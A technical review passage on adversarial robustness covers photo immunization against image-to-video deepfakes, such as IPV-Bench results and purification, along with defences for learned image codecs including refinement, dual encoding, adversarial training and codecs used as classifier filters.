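Preventing the video from resembling the person protects their identity best, but the video may still show the rest of what the prompt describes. Lee and colleagues found that CogVideoX tended to produce clean videos that followed the prompt without showing the person in the photograph. Someone could still publish such a video under the victim's name. Long and colleagues point out that clothing, belongings and private surroundings can also identify a person, so a face-recognition score alone is not enough to test whether the identity is protected.

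These goals also conflict in practice, because a frozen video keeps the resemblance to the photograph that I2V-DETACH tries to remove. The choice of method depends on which misuse the owner fears most, and a single ranking of methods would obscure this.

### An independent test

In *IPV-Bench*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested five protection methods on four generators, using 500 images, a budget of 16/255 and more than 22,000 videos. Their main measure was the FVD between videos from protected images and videos from clean ones. Two random samples of clean videos also differ slightly, so the researchers measured this difference repeatedly and set a threshold that it would exceed only 5% of the time.

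Only 4 of the 20 combinations of method and generator exceeded the threshold. Mist, a method designed for still images, exceeded it on Wan 2.2 and Stable Video Diffusion, but it also changed the photographs most, with a PSNR of 27.1 decibels. I2VGuard exceeded it on Wan 2.2, and VGMShield narrowly exceeded it on Stable Video Diffusion. Random noise exceeded it on two generators, as many as any designed method. Nothing had a measurable effect on Seedance, a commercial service.

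The perturbations were more visible on smooth pictures, such as portraits and open landscapes, than on detailed artworks, but they did not protect any one type of picture consistently better than the others.

FVD compares only whole sets of videos, so it could miss a method that replaces one person with another. *IPV-Bench* also used other measures as a check, but none of them compares the person in the video with the person in the photograph.

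The version of I2VGuard in the test may also have been weak. With a budget of 16/255, it left the photographs at 35.1 decibels. Lee and colleagues' version had half that budget but changed its photographs more, to 30.7 decibels. The two teams used different images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that they did not test quite the same method.

*IPV-Bench* did not include Anti-I2V, Vid-Freeze, Immune2V, I2V-DETACH or LETHE. Its results are a reason to distrust earlier claims of broad protection and to test these newer methods in the same way.

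### Once the photograph is public

The most serious objection to immunization is that an owner can improve the protection of new photographs but cannot update the copies that other people have already saved. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out that an owner loses all control over an image after publishing it. Anyone with a copy can remove the perturbation (called purification) and then use a different model from the one the owner prepared for. They can also keep the copy until better tools appear.

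There is considerable evidence that purification works. *BlurGuard* (2025), a study of protection against image editing, found that existing tools easily bypassed every earlier method it tested. In *IPV-Bench*, Li, Sheng and colleagues applied routine image processing to photographs that normally produce a lot of motion, then repeated part of their test. Mist lost its measurable effect on Stable Video Diffusion under every kind of processing they tried. The exception was I2VGuard on Wan 2.2, which stayed above the threshold each time.

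Defenders attribute these failures to the design of the perturbations. Many methods put much of their pattern into fine detail, which ordinary processing tends to discard. BlurGuard relies on coarser patterns. It remained effective against all seven purification tools in its tests, and some of the tools slightly strengthened it.

Anti-I2V also uses coarse patterns, and its results support the same conclusion. One purification tool raised its face-recognition score on CogVideoX only from 0.46 to 0.49, while raising the score of a version that changed ordinary pixel values from 0.55 to 0.60. Another tool lowered both scores to 0.33, perhaps because it altered the face itself.

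This reply addresses the existing evidence better than it addresses the objection, because a perturbation that survives seven known tools may not survive an eighth, and someone trying to remove it can choose the tool after seeing the photograph. The tests also rarely include adaptive purification, which is designed to defeat one particular protection method.

Immunization can still be worthwhile if it makes casual misuse harder, which is the more modest goal in the title of the PhotoGuard paper, *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. The Decoder's *MIT's PhotoGuard aims to protect original images from AI manipulation and deepfakes* reports the researchers' proposal that developers of generators offer immunization against their own models as a service. A developer has full access to the model and the computing power that most photographers lack. However, the service would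 not cover other companies' generators, and anyone can run an open model such as Wan 2.1 without its developer's involvement.

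## Defending a codec by checking its own output

A codec's correct output is its input, a property Liang and colleagues call "Input-as-Label". The encoder can therefore decode its own file before sending it, compare the result with the picture it received, and try again if the two differ too much. A classifier that labels an altered picture of a bus "ostrich" cannot check its answer this way, because the correct label is not part of its input.

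Suppose an attacker raises a grey patch from brightness 100 to 108, and the codec decodes it as 180. The encoder finds an error of 72 levels. It tries an input of 105, which decodes as 106, and sends the latent for that input instead. The receiver's patch is 2 levels from the altered picture but 6 levels from the original. The encoder never had the original, so it can undo the codec's amplification but not the attacker's own change.

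### Encoding the picture twice

The simplest defence of this kind produces several compressed files and chooses one. Chen and Ma's version, which Bychkov and colleagues included in their benchmark, compresses eight flipped and rotated copies of the picture and keeps the one that decodes with the smallest error.

Song, Choi and Han (2024), in *A Training-Free Defense Framework for Robust Learned Image Compression*, encode the picture once as it is and once after a random transform, then keep the version with the lower value of the codec's usual loss, R + λD. The transform combines flips, quarter turns, stretching and shifting, which gives about 143 million possibilities. The file stores the chosen transform in fewer than 30 bits so that the decoder can reverse it. Clean pictures lose almost nothing because the untransformed version is always a candidate. Transforming every picture would harm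 clean ones, since stretching and shifting lose information.

In one example, an attack raised the bitrate from 0.60 to 13.18 bits per pixel, and the defence brought it back to 0.68. In another, an attack lowered the decoded picture's PSNR from 36.9 to 10.0 decibels, and the defence restored it to 34.4.

An attacker who knows about the defence can't predict which transform the encoder will draw. Song and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive attack that averages the loss over 24 random transforms at every step, with a budget of 4/255. It did more damage than an unprepared attack, especially on Cheng 2020, but the defended codecs still did better than undefended ones did under the ordinary attack. Liang and colleagues argue that attackers can get around such defences because they know all the candidate transforms. They don't report testing this, and with 143 million candidates an attacker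 can only sample them.

Bychkov and colleagues tested nine defences that process the picture before compression against attacks they describe as adaptive. Simply flipping the picture was among the effective defences, which is surprising. If a codec always flips the picture, an attacker who knows this can attack the mirror image and flip the perturbation back. They say the flip works because perturbations do not carry over to the flipped picture, but that would only stop an attacker who did not know about the flip.

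The two strongest defences by ΔVMAF were DISCO and DiffPure, neural networks that clean the picture before compression. But in many cases the undefended codecs still balanced bitrate and quality better, even on attacked pictures. Cleaning can add errors and sometimes makes the file larger.

### Repairing the picture before encoding it

Choosing between candidates only helps if one of them is good. Test-time refinement uses gradients, as an attacker would, to search for a good one. Codec researchers first used it to improve ordinary compression, for example when a codec trained on photographs has to compress screenshots.

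Wu and colleagues were the first to use refinement as a defence. Their encoder adjusts the attacked image in many small steps that lower R + λD, the bitrate plus weighted distortion. On codecs with a separate network for each quality setting, this worked as well as adversarial training or slightly better. On Minnen 2018, with an attacked hyperprior and otherwise clean latent data, adversarial training cut the bitrate from 13.5 bits per pixel to 2.7, and refinement cut it to 0.5. On the variable-rate codec Song 2021, the optimization was unstable and the bitrate in this test stayed at 3.1. All these attacks were grey-box.

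In August 2026, Liang and colleagues reduced the search to a single step. Write x∗ for the picture that the encoder receives and u for the correction it adds. The encoder tries to minimize

R(x∗ + u) + λ₁ · MSE(f(x∗ + u), x∗) − λ₂ · MS-SSIM(f(x∗ + u), x∗).

The first term is the file size, and the other two measure how well the decoded picture matches x∗. The encoder compresses the corrected picture but compares the result with the picture it received.

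The correction u starts as random noise of at most s = 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels. The encoder then takes one step of the same size against the gradient's sign and clips the result:

u₁ = clip(u₀ − s · sign(∇L), −s, s).

If a pixel's correction starts at +3 levels and the gradient is positive, it moves to −7. If it starts at −3, it would move to −13, but clipping stops it at −10. This is PGD in reverse, with the defender lowering the loss that an attacker would raise. In practice, the encoder would keep the correction only if it lowered the loss, so that clean pictures do not get worse. Liang and colleagues turned this check off in their experiments to measure the effect of the correction alone.

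### Why one step can be enough

Liang and colleagues attacked a Kodak photograph with 400 steps of PGD, then repaired it on the codec DCAE using the Adam optimizer with different step sizes. After 100 steps, all the step sizes gave similar results. Large step sizes almost fully repaired the picture in one or two steps, but it then got worse for a while before recovering.

Adam's behaviour explains the setback. Its first step moves every pixel by the full step size in the direction of the gradient's sign. Later steps also depend on earlier gradients, so a large step can go the wrong way. The fast version therefore uses plain sign steps.

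Liang and colleagues report that one large step also repaired images from earlier points in an attack. They conclude that the adversarial region is very thin in the direction of the gradient, and suggest that it is shaped like a winding tube. If so, a defender can leave through the wall at almost any point, while an attacker has to follow the bends.

The experiments support the claim that the region is thin better than the claim about its shape. A region that is thin in one direction could also be a sheet that extends far in others, and a picture can be changed in more than a million directions.

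### Does the defence only hide the gradient?

Many defences against adversarial examples have failed because they only made the gradient useless to the attacker, a problem called gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. The adversarial examples still existed, and a better search found them.

Liang and colleagues argue that refinement is different. The encoder can always choose u = 0, so the best correction u satisfies

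L(x∗ + u) ≤ L(x∗)

for every picture. Refinement can therefore remove adversarial examples but never create new ones. Adversarial training changes the codec's weights, so it may make some previously safe pictures vulnerable.

The inequality is correct but weak. It doesn't show how much the loss falls, and it covers the sum of file size and error, so either one can still rise. It also holds for Song and colleagues' defence, which can always fall back on the untransformed version. With only one refinement step, the inequality depends on a final check, which the experiments left out. Evidence that refinement works therefore has to come from testing it against attacks.

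Liang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. BPDA runs the repair normally but ignores it when computing the gradient. Unroll also calculates how the correction changes when the attacker changes the picture, which requires the derivative of a gradient and much more computation. The sign function in the repair is flat almost everywhere, so they had to approximate its derivative, although they describe Unroll's gradients as exact.

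The table gives averages over several codecs. PGD had 400 steps for the first two attacks and 40 for the last.

| Attack | Result measured | No defence | Refinement, BPDA | Refinement, Unroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality, 16/255 | PSNR | 9.90 dB | 24.58 dB | 25.00 dB |
| File size, 16/255 | Bits per pixel | 17.97 | 11.83 | 11.57 |
| Later classifier, 8/255 | Accuracy | 0.4% | 28.1% | not given |

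A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack targeted both picture quality and file size. Under BPDA, refinement raised PSNR from 7.59 to 26.71 decibels and halved the bitrate from 15.19 to 7.58.

#### The picture recovers, the compression does not

Liang and colleagues do not state which picture they used as the reference for PSNR. It was probably the clean photograph, because their attacks maximize the distance from it. In that case the repair worked very well, since even a perfect codec would score only 24.05 decibels against the clean photograph if every value in its input had changed by 16 levels. If they compared the output with the altered picture instead, the codec still added a typical error of about 15 levels, and the decoded picture would look clearly damaged.

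The bitrate results are poor on either reading. At 11.83 bits per pixel, the file is still about half the size of the uncompressed image. A 768 × 512-pixel photograph would take 581 kilobytes, compared with 883 without the defense. DCAE was an exception, falling from 14.29 to 1.10 bits per pixel under BPDA. If the average weights all five codecs equally, the other four fell only from about 18.9 to 14.5, so a service using one of them would still need a cap on file size.

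The attack in the last row of the table altered pictures so that a classifier labelled them correctly before compression but not afterwards. Liang and colleagues added the classifier's loss to the repair and allowed corrections of up to 15 levels, but almost three-quarters of the pictures still got the wrong label. This repair also requires the encoder to know in advance which classifier will receive the picture.

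#### How strong were the attacks?

A stronger adaptive attack may exist. Each of the 400 PGD steps moved a pixel value by only 0.04 levels, so a value that started at its original level could use the whole budget of 16 only if its gradient never changed sign. The repair starts from new random noise every time, which can change the sign between steps. Attackers usually handle this randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, as Song and colleagues did, but Liang and colleagues don't describe doing this. Unroll also did slightly less damage than BPDA, although it should give the attacker more information.

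### Steering attacks

Refinement also worked against the attack that makes a codec output a chosen picture. The table shows PSNR, presumably measured against the source photograph, for attacks with a budget of 0.10. "Noise" means adding random noise of up to 0.04 before encoding.

| Codec | PSNR, no defence | PSNR, noise | PSNR, refinement | Bpp, no defence | Bpp, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
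| DCAE | 13.0 dB | 19.1 dB | 21.7 dB | 1.31 | 0.14 |
| CCA | 15.7 dB | 21.5 dB | 24.4 dB | 4.08 | 1.97 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 12.6 dB | 16.5 dB | 24.0 dB | 11.15 | 6.24 |

Noise alone produced most of the gain on DCAE and CCA, which fits the idea of a thin adversarial region. The tests were only grey-box because steering attacks are so slow. Grey-box tests are easy to pass, and light JPEG compression also passes them.

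### What checking costs

Liang and colleagues give no encoding times. For a single repair, the encoder must compress and decode the picture, compute a gradient through both networks, and compress the corrected version. The final check adds further encoding and decoding. This takes far less computation than 100 steps of refinement, but still several times what the networks normally do, and the device needs enough memory to compute gradients.

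Song and colleagues' method needs no gradients. On one graphics processor, it raised the encoding time for a small picture from 22 to 39 milliseconds on the simplified Minnen 2018, from 762 to 795 on the full version, and from 765 to 844 on Cheng 2020. The relative increase is small for the two slower codecs because most of their encoding time goes to writing the file, and the method's comparison needs only an estimate of the file's size.

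Refinement has a practical advantage for JPEG AI because a company could add it to its own encoder without changing anything for the receiver. Song and colleagues' method needs a decoder that can read the transform from the file and undo it.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training happens before anyone uses the codec, so it adds nothing to the encoding time. Chen and Ma used it to fine-tune existing codecs. Because the clean photograph is available during training, the codec can learn to remove part of the perturbation, which a repair that compares its output with the altered photograph cannot do.

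Kurihara and Sun tested three training losses on two codecs, using clean and attacked versions of 10,000 pictures. The best loss overall compared the decoded attacked picture with the clean original. The table shows the codec's loss R + λD at the highest quality setting, under an attack that uses the same comparison.

| Codec | Clean, before training | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
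|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 3.11 | 3.34 | 33.3 | 12.8 |
| Ballé 2018, hyperprior | 2.69 | 2.88 | 25.7 | 12.3 |

Training cut the loss under attack by more than half, but it was still about four times the loss on clean pictures. It also raised the loss on clean pictures by just over 7%. A training loss that compared the attacked picture with its own reconstruction, as refinement does, raised the loss on clean pictures by only 1% to 3% but gave almost no protection against attacks on file size. Training the factorized codec took 16 hours. Using weaker attacks during training and updating only the decoder cut this to under 3 hours, with almost the same protection.

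Liang and colleagues say that adversarial training mostly moves the weak points, so an attacker can find new ones by attacking the trained codec. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it does more than move them. They trained eight codecs on attacks against file size and picture quality together, then attacked the trained codecs. The attacks added 0.19 to 0.51 bits per pixel, compared with up to 12.5 before this training. But the codecs had trained on the same kind of attack, and a different kind might work better. All eight codecs also got worse on clean pictures.

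In Song and colleagues' experiments, encoding twice beat adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. But their adversarial training used a single-step attack, which is weaker than the PGD attacks that Kurihara and Sun used. Bychkov and colleagues found no publicly available adversarially trained codec, which makes independent comparisons difficult.

### A codec as a filter for a classifier

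A codec can also protect a classifier from perturbations that were in the picture before compression. Faithful reproduction is a disadvantage here because the codec has to discard the perturbation, as purification tools do with protected photographs. The codec also has no clean picture to check its output against.

*Keep It Real* tests this defence on ImageNet photographs by passing each one through a codec before a standard classifier labels it. The study's main question is whether realism helps the defence. A codec trained for realism fills in plausible detail that it did not store, such as the texture of leaves, so its pictures look natural even where they differ from the original. Some codecs have an adjustable realism setting, so researchers can vary realism without changing the network.

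The table gives the classifier's accuracy with one such codec, CRDR, under white-box PGD.

| Realism | Clean | 4/255, 10 steps | 4/255, 400 steps | 8/255, 10 steps | 8/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| High | 62.0% | 36.1% | 19.2% | 24.4% | 6.5% |

High realism helped at every attack budget. Part of the difference exists without any attack, because errors in the low-realism pictures cause the classifier to make mistakes. But after 400 attack steps at 4/255, high realism preserved 31% of the clean accuracy and low realism only 17%. The absolute protection is modest, and the codec lowers accuracy on clean pictures, which is about 81% without it. The study's main results use only 10 steps, so they greatly overstate the defence against an attacker who runs many more.

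Realistic codecs did badly in Bychkov and colleagues' tests of picture quality, where HiFiC was among the least robust. But HiFiC did better as a filter than Ballé 2018's hyperprior codec, with 11.8% accuracy compared with 1.0% under the strongest attack at 4/255. These findings are compatible because an attack can lower a realistic codec's quality score by changing the texture it generates, while the object in the picture stays recognizable.

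#### When a strong result is an illusion

The same study shows that a test can be badly misleading when the attacker's gradients are useless. With the hyperprior codec as a filter, accuracy under white-box PGD at 8/255 was 79%, the same as on clean pictures. The researchers then replaced the codec's gradient with random numbers, and the result hardly changed, so the real gradient had not helped the attacker. When they instead used the gradient of another network trained to imitate the codec, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

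Repeated JPEG compression failed in a similar way. With 50 rounds of compression, accuracy was 68% when the attacker computed the gradient through all 50 rounds, but 7% when the attacker computed it through only one.

To check whether realism, too, merely hides gradients, the researchers measured how much the loss varied around attacked pictures. The loss was equally uneven at low and high realism, and much smoother for the classifier alone. CRDR therefore hides gradients to some extent, but realism does not seem to add to this. Liang and colleagues did not try attacking refinement through an imitation network, which would be a useful further test.

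Diffusion models can also clean pictures for a classifier. In a small test at 8/255, the classifier's accuracy after 100 attack steps was about 20% with a diffusion-based filter and 9% with CRDR at high realism. But the filter needed more than an hour to process 100 pictures, while CRDR needed 1.5 seconds.

The researchers put the CRDR codec in front of 11 of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, which already resist attacks without it. Accuracy fell for every one, on both clean and attacked images. The most accurate of them at 4/255 dropped from 70.7% to 66.8%. The compression may discard details that these classifiers rely on.
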